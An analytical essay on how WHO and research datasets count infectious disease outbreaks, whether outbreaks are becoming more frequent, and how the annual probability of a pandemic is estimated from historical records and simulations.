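In *The World Health Organization's Disease Outbreak News*, Carlson, Boyce and colleagues (2023) count 2,789 reports from 1996 to 2019, an average of 116 a year. Each update is a new report, so a long epidemic adds more to the total than a short one. Ebola has 308 reports and MERS has 316, 179 of them about Saudi Arabia. Counting reports suits the team's purpose, which was to preserve a record of what WHO chose to announce.

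WHO's outbreak reports are less suited to estimating a base rate because their coverage is uneven. Egypt has 115 reports and neighbouring Libya has none, which the team links to the collapse of Libya's health system after two civil wars. Reports of H1N1 influenza stop in 2010, even though a 2015 epidemic in India had more than 30,000 cases. Carlson and colleagues criticised WHO for not disclosing how it selects outbreaks. A year later, Lata and colleagues described the selection process, which partly answers this criticism, but criteria such as public interest still leave a lot to the staff's discretion.

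*Global distribution and health impact of infectious disease outbreaks, 1996–2023* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists 3,013 "outbreak events", or 108 a year, after excluding COVID-19, non-infectious conditions and outbreaks confined to animals. In practice these are reports too, so 3,013 can't be used as the number of outbreaks. The dataset has 112 SARS events in 2003, but SARS was a single epidemic that WHO reported on almost daily. The case numbers are also inflated. The paper attributes 306,203 cases to SARS, when the epidemic had about 8,000. It appears to have added up the running totals from successive updates, counting the same patients dozens of times.

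Torres Munguía, Badarau and colleagues (2022), in *A global dataset of pandemic- and epidemic-prone disease outbreaks*, derived 1,562 outbreaks from 2,721 reports. They removed reports about matters such as expert meetings and travel requirements, and split any report that covered several countries or diseases. For example, a report on meningitis in Burundi, Rwanda and Tanzania became three entries. To avoid counting updates as separate outbreaks, they then kept one entry for each disease in each country in each calendar year, treating all animal and pandemic influenza viruses as one disease.

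The team then added 665 COVID-19 entries from a separate WHO database, one for every country and year with at least one case. This brought the total to 2,227 entries from January 1996 to March 2022, of which COVID-19 makes up 30%. The average is 85 outbreaks a year with COVID-19 and 60 without it. Torres Munguía and colleagues use nearly the same unit as the WHO handbook that gave 187 events a year, but they could count only what WHO had made public.

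The smallest count comes from a study of whether wars and natural disasters lead to outbreaks. Culver, Rochat and Cookson (2017), in *Public health implications of complex emergencies and natural disasters*, reviewed 963 reports from 2005 to 2014 and found that only 355 announced a new outbreak. They counted an outbreak again for each further year it lasted, which brought the total to 384, or about 38 a year.

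The 2009 influenza pandemic accounts for 104 of the 384 events. Without it, the average falls to 28 a year, and the yearly totals stay between 20 and 37. The average would still have been 28 if Culver and colleagues had kept the pandemic as one event instead of 104. Leaving out the decade's only pandemic, rather than counting it once, therefore makes little difference to the average, which somebody might use to forecast pandemics.

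### The yearly counts side by side

The table below converts each total to an annual average. For Fitzner's figures, this means multiplying a typical month by 12.

| Source | What one entry stands for | Period | Hazards included | Entries per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO, report to its assembly | Verified threat | 2024 | All | 494 |
| Fitzner | Newly verified event | 2025 | All | 420 |
| WHO, Event Management System | Recorded event, confirmed or not | 2001–2020 | All | 366 |
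| WHO, Event Management System | Substantiated event | 2001–2020 | All | 251 |
| WHO, Event Management System | Substantiated event | 2001–2020 | Infectious diseases | 201 |
| Carlson and colleagues | Public report, including updates | 1996–2019 | All that WHO reported on | 116 |
| Liu and colleagues | Public report, including updates | 1996–2023 | Infectious diseases except COVID-19 | 108 |
| Torres Munguía and colleagues | One disease in one country in one year | January 1996–March 2022 | Infectious diseases | 85 (60 without COVID-19) |
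| WHO, confidential site for states | New event posted | 2007–2020 | All | 58 |
| Culver and colleagues | Outbreak, counted again in each year it lasts | 2005–2014 | Infectious diseases | 38 (28 without the 2009 pandemic) |

The 1,483 epidemic events that the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board published, about 185 a year, fall between the internal records and the public ones.

The highest figure is nearly 18 times the lowest, but this need not affect a forecast of pandemics if the count and the share of events that become pandemics come from the same source. At the illustrative rate of 0.02 pandemics a year from the earlier sections, that share is one in 1,400 for a count of 28 outbreaks a year and one in 24,700 for 494 verified threats. Multiplying either share by its own count gives 0.02. A forecaster who applied the share of one in 1,400 to WHO's 494 threats would wrongly expect 0.35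 pandemics a year, or about one every three years.

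## Why do the counts differ, and are outbreaks becoming more frequent?

Different definitions account for much of the gap between counts of 28 and 494 outbreaks a year. A forecaster can avoid being misled by this gap by taking both the count and the share of events that become pandemics from the same source. But this method fails if the source changes over time, because a share calculated from old records no longer applies to the new count.

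WHO recorded 5,472 events in its Event Management System from 2001 to 2016, including 373 in 2016. Its total for 2001 to 2020 was 7,321, including 471 in 2020. From 2017 to 2019, it therefore recorded an average of about 460 events a year, almost a quarter more than in 2016. Outbreaks may have become more common, or WHO's staff may have recorded a larger share of them.

### One epidemic, many entries

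In 2020, WHO's staff entered COVID-19 as a separate event in 218 countries and territories, which accounts for most of that year's 241 confirmed COVID-19 events. The total for the year was hardly higher than in the three years before, so the number of other events must have fallen by about half, from 460 to 230. Lockdowns probably prevented some outbreaks, and staff who were busy with the pandemic probably didn't record others.

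The 2009 influenza pandemic affected the count by Culver and colleagues in the same two ways. It accounted for 104 of that year's 124 entries, leaving only 20 other outbreaks, the fewest in the decade. A pandemic therefore inflates a yearly count with its own entries and leaves some other outbreaks uncounted.

The Ebola epidemic of 2026 could count as one, five or nine events, depending on the counting rule. It is one epidemic with one source, but WHO lists confirmed cases in five countries. Counting every country that had a patient would give nine, because the Congolese figure includes four patients in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Germany, and Nigeria's only patient went to Switzerland for treatment.

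The unit matters even more once a disease has spread everywhere. *Global trends of pandemic-prone and epidemic-prone disease outbreaks in 2024* (Torres Munguía and Martínez-Zarzoso, 2026) estimates 301 outbreaks in 2024, more than three times the average of 85 a year in the earlier dataset by Torres Munguía and colleagues. About 90% of the 301 involve five diseases: COVID-19, dengue, yellow fever, influenza and Oropouche virus disease, an insect-borne fever. That leaves only about 30 entries for all other diseases. If the 2024 estimate counts COVID-19 as the earlier dataset does, with one entry per country per year, the disease will add entries every year that countries report it, even without a new outbreak in the ordinary sense.

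### What WHO leaves out of its public reports

WHO's Disease Outbreak News can contain very few reports on even the largest epidemics. *The WHO Disease Outbreak News during the Covid-19 pandemic* (Weets, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the 242 reports published in the series from 2020 to 2023. Only nine concerned COVID-19, all from 2020 (WHO counts eight), and none covered the Omicron variant, which caused a worldwide surge in cases and deaths. Mpox, formerly called monkeypox, had 14 reports, all but one published before WHO declared it an international emergency in July 2022.

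WHO moved its updates on both epidemics to situation reports, which are better suited to a long emergency. As a result, an epidemic can drop out of the series just as it becomes important. Ebola had 45 reports in the same four years, five times as many as COVID-19.

Selection also hides trends. Carlson and colleagues found no consistent rise or fall in the yearly number of public reports from 1996 to 2019, which ranged from 59 in 2011 to 205 in 2014. WHO's internal database grew over part of the same period, so people can cite the internal record to argue that outbreaks are increasing or the public one to dispute it. The public record is weaker evidence because WHO's staff choose what to include and might publish about 100 reports a year regardless of how many outbreaks there were.

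### Outbreaks that nobody reports

An outbreak is counted only if a patient reaches someone who can identify the disease. Gibb, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *The anthropogenic fingerprint on emerging infectious diseases*, measured how much this matters. They collected 58,319 records of 32 diseases. Each record represents at least one confirmed case in one place and year. They compared these places with a sample of other inhabited places and estimated how features such as forest cover, livestock and distance from health care change the odds of a recorded outbreak.

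For the typical disease, the odds of a recorded outbreak fell by 32% for every additional hour of travel to the nearest health facility, so three extra hours would reduce them to 31% (0.68³) of their original value. The drop ranged from 1% to 97% per hour across diseases, but most had more records near clinics and cities. Because this held even for rural diseases such as anthrax, Gibb and colleagues attribute most of the pattern to detection. They also cite an estimate that up to half of all Ebola outbreaks may never have been identified.

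The study compares places rather than years, but it suggests how a false trend could arise. If the association is causal, a new clinic that cuts travel time by an hour would raise the odds of a recorded outbreak by 47% (1/0.68 = 1.47), even if the disease itself had not changed.

In 2017, Nigeria recorded its first monkeypox infection in 39 years, and health workers then found suspected cases in 21 states. Talisuna, Okiro and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial and temporal distribution of infectious disease epidemics*, attribute the discovery to a more sensitive surveillance system. Doctors had not previously been required to report the disease, so the 39 years without a recorded case are poor evidence that it was absent.

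Governments may also choose not to announce an outbreak they know about, because other countries can respond by restricting travel and trade, as many did when Omicron appeared. Weets and colleagues call that response an unprecedented breakdown of international norms and expect it to cause problems in future outbreaks. States can also ask WHO to keep a notification confidential, which keeps the event out of public datasets but not out of WHO's own.

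The 341 unverifiable events in WHO's database give a rough idea of the size of this problem. If all of them were real, the confirmed total of 5,013 would be 7% higher. That is a modest correction, but it covers only outbreaks that WHO had already heard about. Governments' ratings of their own preparedness can't fill the gap, because countries may withhold information in those ratings too (Fanelli, Cescatti and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing the risk of diseases with epidemic and pandemic potential*).

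### New staff, new rules and new software

WHO attributes part of the rise in recorded events since 2013 to staff training and better use of its database. It also mentions its work with governments to improve their surveillance, partly through simulation exercises, which can apparently lead officials to report more events.

Local practice greatly affects the counts. WHO's Western Pacific office keeps a separate database, in which *Regional event-based surveillance in WHO's Western Pacific Region* (Lowbridge, Chiew and colleagues, 2020) counted 2,396 events from July 2008 to June 2017, or 266 a year. WHO's global database averages about 110 a year for the Western Pacific, South-East Asia and the Eastern Mediterranean combined, though over a somewhat different period.

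The regional numbers also jump in ways that are hard to explain by disease alone:

| Type of event | 2010–11 | 2011–12 | 2012–13 | 2014–15 | 2015–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious diseases | 206 | 114 | 47 | 70 | 208 |
| Disasters and other events | 15 | 94 | 99 | 101 | 102 |

The sixfold rise in recorded disasters in one year does not reflect an equal rise in disasters themselves. Lowbridge and colleagues explain that the office had no standard definition of an event, and that its criteria for disasters may have made staff quicker to include them. Many of the people who entered the data were trainees, volunteers and interns who rotated every two months. The spread of Zika in 2016 may account for some of the later rise in recorded infectious diseases, but the office also joined WHO's new emergencies programme that year and broadened what it looked for.

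More staff do not necessarily produce a higher count. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the African Union's health agency, started a new event database in June 2020. According to *Establishing an early warning event management system at Africa CDC*, six staff entered 93 events in the rest of that year, 13 staff entered 126 in 2021, and eight staff entered 197 in 2022. The 2020 count covers less than seven months and is equivalent to about 164 events in a full year, so the rate fell in 2021, when the team was largest, and rose in 2022, after it had shrunk.

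A new publication can have a similar effect. Talisuna and colleagues found 58 epidemics in WHO's African region in 2016 and more than 100 in both 2017 and 2018. They warn that better surveillance may explain part of the increase. One of their main sources was a weekly bulletin that WHO's African office launched in March 2017, so they didn't have it for 2016. They did have other sources for that year, but because the count nearly doubled when the bulletin began, the increase is weak evidence that epidemics became more frequent.

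### Three ways for a count to rise

A count of outbreaks can rise because pathogens pass from animals to people (spillover) more often, or because outbreaks grow larger before they end, so more of them are noticed. Both changes make the world more dangerous. The count can also rise without any increase in danger, because health workers detect a larger share of the outbreaks that occur.

Raw counts cannot separate these causes. *Outbreaks of Vector-Borne and Zoonotic Diseases* reports a rank correlation of 0.99 between the year and the number of recorded zoonotic (animal-origin) outbreaks from 1990 to 2016. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the number rose every year, by any amount. The world's area of oil palm has a correlation of 0.98 over the same years. Internet use and the number of diagnostic laboratories, both of which would help people detect outbreaks, also grew, so they would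 correlate with the number of recorded outbreaks about as well.

To find out whether the increase is real, researchers therefore try to correct for the effort put into finding outbreaks. The best-known attempt, *Global trends in emerging infectious diseases* (Jones and colleagues, 2008), lists 335 occasions between 1940 and 2004 on which an infectious disease newly emerged in people. The number per decade rose from just over 20 in the 1940s to almost 100 in the 1980s, then fell to about 80 in the 1990s, according to *Global Emerging Pathogens, Poverty and Vulnerability*, which links the peak to HIV.

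To correct for reporting, Jones and colleagues used the number of articles in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* as a measure of research effort. If new diseases and articles both doubled, the corrected rate would stay the same. With this correction, they still found a significant increase over time. For comparisons between places, they used the countries where the articles' authors lived, according to *Global hotspots and correlates of emerging zoonotic diseases*.

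Dividing by the number of articles is a reasonable but crude correction. *Global Distribution of Outbreaks of Water-Associated Infectious Diseases* shows that publications and recorded outbreaks rose together from 1991 to 2008. More research leads to more discoveries, but a new epidemic also leads to more research, as HIV did on a huge scale. The correction may therefore remove part of a real increase. It may also miss an improvement in detection that produces few articles, such as a cheaper laboratory test.

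A bigger problem for anyone forecasting pandemics is that Jones and colleagues counted cases of drug resistance. *Infectious disease emergence and global change* points out that these make up 64 of the 335 events, including seven resistant forms of a single bacterium. They are serious, but they result from the use of medicines, not from new contact with animals. *Emergence of epidemic diseases* found articles citing the Jones paper for opposite conclusions, one for a steady two new viruses a year over a century and another for an unprecedented rate of emergence. It interprets the data as clearly showing a rising rate only for bacterial diseases in the 1980s, with a modest increase in diseases from wildlife.

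*Global rise in human infectious disease outbreaks* (Smith and colleagues, 2014) used far more data, covering 12,102 outbreaks of 215 diseases from 1980 to 2013, with more than 44 million cases. The number of outbreaks rose even after correction for surveillance and communications, including internet use, but the number of cases per person fell.

A fall in cases alongside a rise in outbreaks could mean that health services were controlling outbreaks better or, if the correction was incomplete, that they were finding more small ones. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* favours better detection as a major explanation for the rise, because richer countries dominated the reports in the 1980s but reporting was much more even by 2009. Sanitation and nutrition were improving in many poorer countries over this period, which should have reduced outbreaks there.

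The outbreaks in this dataset average about 3,600 cases (44 million/12,102), but *Characteristics of the 100 largest modern zoonotic disease outbreaks* notes that the typical outbreak has fewer than 100, while a single *Salmonella* outbreak in the United States in 1985 infected more than 160,000 people. Because a few very large outbreaks determine the number of cases and most outbreaks are small, the number of outbreaks can easily rise while the number of cases falls, or the reverse.

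### The best evidence for a real increase

*Historical trends demonstrate a pattern of increasingly frequent and severe spillover events of high-consequence zoonotic viruses* (Meadows et al., 2023) deals with detection differently, by concentrating on a few severe viruses, such as Ebola and Nipah, whose outbreaks are harder to overlook. Excluding COVID-19, the number of spillover events rose by 4.98% a year (95% confidence interval 3.2% to 6.8%). At that rate, the number doubles about every 14 years. Deaths rose by 8.7% a year (4.1% to 13.6%).

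*Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Emerging Viral Zoonotic Diseases, 2016–2026*, which summarises these results, suggests that deaths rose faster than events because surveillance had become better at finding small events. But finding more small events would make events rise faster than deaths, because it adds many events and few deaths. The figures imply that deaths per event grew by about 3.5% a year (1.087/1.0498), which points to larger or deadlier outbreaks. This growth may depend heavily on the West African Ebola epidemic, which killed more than 11,000 people between 2013 and 2016.

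In the review's own analysis, spillover events increased by 5.3% a year from 2016 to 2026. This is close to the earlier result, but both increases could partly reflect the same improvement in detection. By the review's count, five of the eight international emergencies that WHO had declared for any disease fell within those ten years. But WHO has only been able to declare such emergencies since 2007, so the comparison is between five in about ten years and three in about nine, a difference that chance could easily produce.

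Severe spillover events have probably become more frequent. The main evidence is that the increase also appears for viruses that are hard to miss. The rate of increase is much less clear. If half of all Ebola outbreaks go unidentified, better detection could explain a good part of a 5% annual increase. Ordinary fluctuations are also far larger than the trend. For example, WHO's count of health events rose by 33% from 2021 to 2022, according to Down To Earth's *Africa reported 30% of global acute public health events*.

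A forecaster could reasonably consider growth rates from zero to about 5% a year. Over 20 years, 5% growth would multiply the yearly number of spillover events by 2.6, so the choice of growth rate can matter more than the choice of dataset. Pandemics would not necessarily increase by the same factor, because most pathogens that infect people from animals spread poorly between people. None of these studies shows an increase in pandemics.

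### How better detection looks like more outbreaks

Suppose that 1,000 outbreaks occur each year. Forty of them are large, and health agencies record all of those. The other 960 are small, and agencies record 160 of them, which makes 200 in total. The recorded total can then rise by 30% in two ways:

| | First year | Better detection | More outbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreaks that occur | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,300 |
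| Large outbreaks recorded | 40 | 40 | 52 |
| Small outbreaks recorded | 160 | 220 | 208 |
| Total recorded | 200 | 260 | 260 |

The totals alone don't show whether outbreaks are really becoming more frequent. The number of large outbreaks gives a clue, because it rises only when there really are more outbreaks, but even that rise takes time to detect. If outbreaks occur independently, a yearly count that averages about 40 will often be six or more above or below that average, so a single year with 52 would suggest an increase but not prove one.

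The same mistake distorts forecasts of pandemics. At the illustrative rate from the earlier sections, one in 10,000 recorded events becomes a pandemic, which gives one pandemic every 50 years at 200 events a year. If better detection raises the count to 260 and a forecaster keeps the old share, the forecast becomes one pandemic every 38 years. Lowering the share to one in 13,000 corrects this and keeps the forecast at one every 50 years.

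Better detection could reduce the risk while raising the count, because health workers can contain an outbreak more easily if they find it early. Talisuna and colleagues report that the average time to control an outbreak in WHO's African region fell from 418 days in 2016 to 51 days in 2018. Some of that drop may come from detecting more small outbreaks, which tend to end sooner and bring down the average.

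### AI-assisted surveillance and budget cuts

Two recent changes are likely to affect detection in opposite directions. On 13 October 2025, WHO, the European Commission and Germany's health ministry launched a new, AI-assisted version of Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, the system that gathers online reports for WHO's analysts.

More powerful software does not necessarily raise the count of events, because people still have to assess and verify what it finds. In the week of 15 June 2026, WHO's teams screened about 666,000 raw signals. They selected 36 for detailed assessment, of which 33 were distinct, and passed on 23 for further action. They verified four new events. If the software doubled the number of raw signals but analysts could still assess only 36, the count of events might not change.

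If the software picks out better signals, the effect could be large. For example, if the old version would have missed one of the four events that week, the new version raised the count by a third, from three to four, without any additional outbreak. WHO could measure the effect by running both versions on the same weeks and counting the events that only the new one finds. Without such a test, forecasters should treat October 2025 as a break in the series and not calculate a trend across it. This matters particularly for judging the risk from AI, because a rise in recorded outbreaks after that date could come from AI's help with detection rather than from misuse.

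Cuts to surveillance would have the opposite effect. An editorial in the June issue of WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* describes "massively shrinking budgets" for development aid over the previous year, but does not estimate how much surveillance countries have lost. The same issue reports that staff shortages, poor logistics and insecurity were severely limiting the detection of Ebola cases in Congo. Some areas that had only just begun to report cases had patients who had fallen ill about six weeks earlier, in early May. WHO does not blame the aid cuts for this, but further staff losses would presumably lengthen such delays.

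If the new software raised detection by 30% and the cuts then lowered it by 30%, the 200 recorded outbreaks in the example would become 182 (200 × 1.3 × 0.7). Outbreaks would appear to have fallen by 9% when only detection had changed. The mix of recorded outbreaks would also change, because software that reads online reports helps most where there are many journalists and internet users, while losing a clinic does the most harm where there are few other ways to notice an outbreak. An Ebola outbreak in a remote district could therefore go unrecorded even in a year when the worldwide count rose.

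## How likely is a pandemic in any one year?

The simplest way to forecast pandemics from a count of events is to use the past ratio of pandemics to events. WHO substantiated 5,013 events from 2001 to 2020, and there were two pandemics in that period, the 2009 influenza and COVID-19. That is about one pandemic per 2,500 events, four times the share used for illustration in earlier sections.

### Why the ratio fails for a new event

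The ratio of pandemics to events is very uncertain because it is based on only two pandemics. A 95% interval runs from about one in 700 to one in 20,000. The ratio also doesn't help forecast the yearly rate of pandemics, because multiplying it by WHO's yearly number of events just returns the two pandemics in 20 years from which it was calculated.

Applying the ratio to a single new event is a worse mistake. Suppose that 4,900 of 5,000 events are outbreaks such as food poisoning, each with a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a pandemic. The other 100 are new respiratory viruses that already pass between people, each with a one-in-50 chance. On average, the first group produces about 0.005 pandemics and the second two, so the overall ratio is almost exactly one in 2,500.

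No event in this example has a probability close to one in 2,500. A forecaster who used that figure would overstate the danger from a food outbreak by a factor of 400 and understate the danger from a new respiratory virus by a factor of 50. If the first reports left a 10% chance that an event belonged to the dangerous group, the forecaster should estimate about one in 500 (0.1 × 1/50) and revise that as laboratories and contact tracers learn more.

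The ratio also falls whenever better surveillance adds harmless events to the count, even if pandemics are as frequent as before.

### Why most introductions die out

Even a pathogen that spreads well between people often fails to start an epidemic, because the first few patients may happen to infect nobody. Suppose that four out of five infected people infect no one and the fifth infects ten. The average is two new infections per patient, enough for exponential growth. But the first patient has an 80% chance of infecting nobody, which ends the outbreak immediately. If the first patient infects ten people, all ten chains of infection still have about a 16% chance of dying out. Altogether, about 83% of such outbreaks die out (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.16).

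Introductions so often die out by chance because the virus spreads unevenly. If every patient infected exactly two others, the average would be the same, but no introduction would die out by chance. Respiratory viruses can spread very unevenly, as when one SARS patient infected ten people in a Hong Kong hotel.

A virus is less likely to die out by chance if it enters the population repeatedly or has already infected several people. If the same virus entered the population ten times, the chance that all ten introductions died out would be only 16%. With 20 people infected at once, the chance of extinction without control measures would be about 2.5%. Chance may therefore offer little further protection once an outbreak is large enough for a surveillance system to detect. By contrast, a pathogen whose average patient infects fewer than one other person dies out however often it enters the population,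 unless it changes.

### Counting the pandemics themselves

The number of events cancels out, so a forecaster can count pandemics directly. The usual list has five since 1918: the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and COVID-19. Five in the 108 years from 1918 to 2025 is a rate of about 4.6% a year, or one every 22 years.

The 95% interval is wide, roughly 2% to 10% a year, because the period contains so few pandemics. A true rate of 2% would produce five or more pandemics in a period of this length about 7% of the time, and a rate of 10% would produce five or fewer about 4% of the time.

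The starting year also affects the result. Counting from 1918 pushes the rate up because the period starts with a pandemic. The table shows some alternative periods, all ending in 2025. The longest also includes the influenza pandemic of 1889.

| First year of the count | Pandemics | Years | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 6 | 137 | 4.4% |
| 1900 | 5 | 126 | 4.0% |
| 1918 | 5 | 108 | 4.6% |
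| 1919 | 4 | 107 | 3.7% |
| 2000 | 2 | 26 | 7.7% |

All of these rates lie well within the interval of 2% to 10%, so the choice of starting year adds less uncertainty than the small number of pandemics does. The rate since 2000 is the highest, but two pandemics in 26 years are weak evidence that the danger has grown.

Deciding what counts as a pandemic is harder. In 1977 an influenza virus that had disappeared two decades earlier returned and spread around the world, mostly among people too young to have immunity. Lists of pandemics often omit it because it was mild and the virus was not new, and it is also missing from Madhav and colleagues' table of notable respiratory epidemics. *Global health 2050* (Jamison, Summers and colleagues, 2024), the report of a commission on health investment, counts "at least four influenza pandemics" between 1918 and COVID-19, which probably includes 1977.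 Adding the 1977 event raises the rate to 5.6%, but its suspected human origin is a reason to leave it out of an estimate of natural risk.

HIV has killed more than 40 million people, far more than the pandemics of 1957, 1968 and 2009 combined. It is a pandemic by any ordinary definition, and including it along with 1977 would raise the rate to 6.5%. But it spread unnoticed for decades, so it has no clear starting year, and it kills over years rather than weeks. Forecasters should therefore include HIV when estimating how often a new disease kills millions, but not when estimating how often a fast respiratory disease overwhelms hospitals.

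The five pandemics on the usual list also differ enormously in severity. To compare them, Madhav and colleagues work out how many people each would have killed if the same share of the world's 2020 population had died:

| Pandemic | Deaths at the time | Equivalent in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1918 influenza | 20–100 million | 87–433 million |
| 1957 influenza | 0.7–1.5 million | 1.9–4.0 million |
| 1968 influenza | 1 million | 2.2 million |
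| 2009 influenza | 0.15–0.58 million | 0.16–0.62 million |
| COVID-19, to the end of 2022 | 6.5 million reported | 6.5 million |

Only the 1918 influenza was at least as deadly as COVID-19. Together they make two such pandemics in 108 years, or 1.9% a year, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 6.5%. The more severe the pandemic, the fewer past cases there are, and this period has none worse than 1918. Researchers estimate the probability of such extremes by fitting a curve to a longer history or by simulating hypothetical pandemics.

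### Four centuries of epidemics

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) collected 476 documented epidemics since 1600 and used 395 of them, all from 1600 to 1945, to study how severe epidemics become. They left out diseases that are still active, such as HIV, malaria and COVID-19. They also left out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments ended, and so dropped everything after 1945. They merged overlapping epidemics of the same disease, so several outbreaks of plague in Europe could become one entry.

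The intensity of an epidemic, a measure of its severity, is the number of deaths it causes per year for every thousand people in the world. The 1918 influenza had an intensity of 5.7. COVID-19 caused about 3.5 million reported deaths in its first 72 weeks, or 2.5 million a year, for an intensity of 0.33. Because intensity is an annual rate, a slow epidemic can kill more people in total than a fast one and still have a lower intensity.

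The team had death counts for only 182 of the 395 epidemics. Another 108 were known only to have killed fewer than 10,000 people each. For the remaining 105, the team knew only when they occurred and how long they lasted, and it treated them as minor. In all, 62% of the epidemics fell below a threshold of 0.001 deaths per 1,000 people a year, or about 8,000 deaths a year in today's population.

For the other 38%, the team fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, a curve that statisticians use for values above a threshold. The chance that an epidemic reaches intensity *i* or more is

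H(*i*) = 0.38 × [1 + 1.40 × (*i* − 0.001)/0.0113]^(−0.71)

This curve gives a probability of about 0.026, or one epidemic in 38, for COVID-19's intensity of 0.33, and 0.0035, or one in 285, for the intensity of the 1918 influenza. The 1918 influenza was 17 times as intense as COVID-19 but, on this curve, only about 7.5 times as rare.

A distribution like this has a heavy tail, so the probability of extreme values falls slowly. In the tail of the epidemic curve, an epidemic ten times as intense is still about a fifth as likely (10^(−0.71) = 0.19). Adult height, by contrast, has a thin tail, so nobody is four metres tall even though many people are two metres tall.

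Heavy tails make averages unreliable. With an exponent between 0 and −1, as here, the curve has no finite average, so however many epidemics a researcher includes, the calculated average keeps jumping whenever a new one is the largest so far. The world's population limits the real death toll, but the average of past epidemics is still a poor guide to the next century if the worst one has not happened yet.

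To get a yearly probability, the team also needed the number of epidemics per year. This number varied ninefold over the centuries and reached 12 in the busiest year, so the team did not assume a constant rate. If each epidemic has a 99% chance of staying below some level, the chance that all *n* epidemics in a year stay below it is 0.99^*n*. The team calculated this chance for every year in a 20-year window and took the average. For three years with zero, one and three epidemics, the average would be (1 + 0.99 + 0.97)/3, or 98.7%, so the chance of at least one epidemic exceeding the level in a given year would be 1.3%.

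The team used the epidemics recorded from 2000 to 2019 and the curve from before 1945 to calculate how often epidemics as intense as COVID-19 or the 1918 influenza should now occur.

### What the correction changed

According to the original version of the study, as Marani and colleagues published it in August 2021, the return period was 59 years for COVID-19's intensity and 400 years for that of 1918. Both figures are wrong. The journal published *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) in March 2023, and the data page, *A Global Epidemics Dataset (1500-2020)* (2021), attributes the new results to revised code that corrects an error. It doesn't explain what the error was. The new return periods are more than twice as long:

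| Event | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19's intensity | 59 years | 129 years |
| Eight times COVID-19's intensity | 209 years | 523 years |
| 1918's intensity, at today's rate of epidemics | 400 years | 877 years |
| 1918's intensity, at the rate around 1918 | 91 years | 181 years |
| 1918's intensity, if new epidemics become three times as frequent | 127 years | 292 years |

The corrected figures imply that the team recorded about 0.3 epidemics a year in the recent period, or about six in 20 years, compared with about 1.6 a year around 1918. The team uses the same curve for both periods, so a repeat of 1918 looks much less likely now than it did then only because the team recorded fewer epidemics a year.

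The most quoted result of the study is that a person has a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic similar to COVID-19 in their lifetime. This is doubly misleading. Marani and colleagues calculated it from the return period of 209 years:

1 − (1 − 1/209)^100 = 0.38

That return period is for an epidemic eight times as intense as COVID-19. The team chose the factor of eight because a model of Italy's epidemic suggested that some countries would have had up to eight times as many deaths without control measures. The 38% is therefore the chance of an epidemic much worse than COVID-19 during a lifetime, which the team set at 100 years for simplicity. With the original return period of 59 years, the lifetime chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 would have been 82%.

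With the corrected return periods, the lifetime chance is 17% for the worse event and 54% for an event as intense as COVID-19. The corrected version of the paper by Marani and colleagues gives the 17% in its main text, but the summary on its first page still has the old 38%.

Some readers also misread the return period as a deadline. The Week's *Next major pandemic will hit ‘by 2080 at the latest’* reported that the next pandemic would come within 59 years. Even with a return period of 59 years, the chance of no such pandemic in that time would be 36%. With the corrected return period, it is 63%.

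The corrected intervals are narrow, at 120 to 140 years for COVID-19's intensity, but they account only for errors in the historical record. The team calculated them by randomly changing every recorded intensity by up to 50% in either direction and repeating the analysis 10,000 times. This doesn't test whether a curve from a world without antibiotics or air travel still applies, or whether COVID-19's intensity was really 0.33, a figure based on reported deaths. WHO later estimated that 14.8 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than expected without the pandemic. At that toll the intensity would be about 0.95, and the same curve would give a return period of roughly 260 years.

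There is also reason to think the corrected return periods are too long. Vaccines, antibiotics and sanitation have greatly reduced epidemics of smallpox, plague and typhus, so there are fewer epidemics each year. The method lowers the estimated risk of an influenza pandemic in the same proportion, even though there were three between 1957 and 2009. This is the two-group problem again. The method holds constant the share of epidemics that can become pandemics, but that share should rise if the total falls mainly because old diseases are under control.

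### Simulating next year 100,000 times

Madhav and colleagues argue that history is too short and too badly recorded to show the full range of possible pandemics. They borrow a method from insurers, who face the same problem with earthquakes and hurricanes. They build a large catalogue of simulated events instead of fitting a curve to past ones.

Each simulated epidemic starts in a randomly chosen country, with more weight given to places where animal viruses are more likely to infect people. The computer also picks random values for how easily the virus spreads, how many patients die, when governments respond and when vaccines arrive. It then simulates the virus's spread through a model of the world's population and travel until transmission stops.

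The model by Madhav and colleagues uses historical data to set how often epidemics start. It draws the gap between influenza pandemics from a distribution that ranges from 5 to 135 years. Coronaviruses similar to MERS cause 15 to 26 events a year in the model, and those similar to SARS cause zero to four. The model's catalogue contains 100,000 simulated years, each a possible version of next year.

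To find the annual exceedance probability, the team sorts the years by their total deaths. The 1,000th worst of the 100,000 years has about 68 million deaths, so the chance of at least that many in a given year is 1%. The main results for respiratory diseases are:

| Deaths worldwide | Chance in one year | Chance in 10 years | Chance in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million | 6.3% | 48% | 80% |
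| At least 10 million | 4.2% | 35% | 66% |
| At least 25 million | 2.6% | 23% | 48% |
| At least 100 million | 0.6% | 5.8% | 14% |

Two example simulations show how fairly small differences in spread and fatality can produce such large events in the catalogue. In both, a patient initially infects about 1.7 other people on average. Control measures bring this down to 0.99 in the first and 1.05 in the second, where the disease is also two and a half times as deadly. The first pandemic kills 12 million people and the second kills 83 million, about seven times as many.

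The simulated pandemics are somewhat more frequent than real ones. A rate of 4.2% a year implies four or five pandemics with at least 10 million deaths, adjusted for population, in the last 108 years. Only two occurred, the 1918 influenza and COVID-19 (counting its unreported deaths). A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six, so it doesn't refute the model. The team also expects the past rate to understate future risk, because outbreaks of animal origin appear to be increasing.

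Outsiders cannot test much of the model because Ginkgo Bioworks, the biotechnology company where most of the team worked, keeps the code and part of the data confidential. As the team acknowledges, the published confidence intervals cover only the uncertainty from simulating a limited number of years. They do not cover the possibility that the model is wrong.

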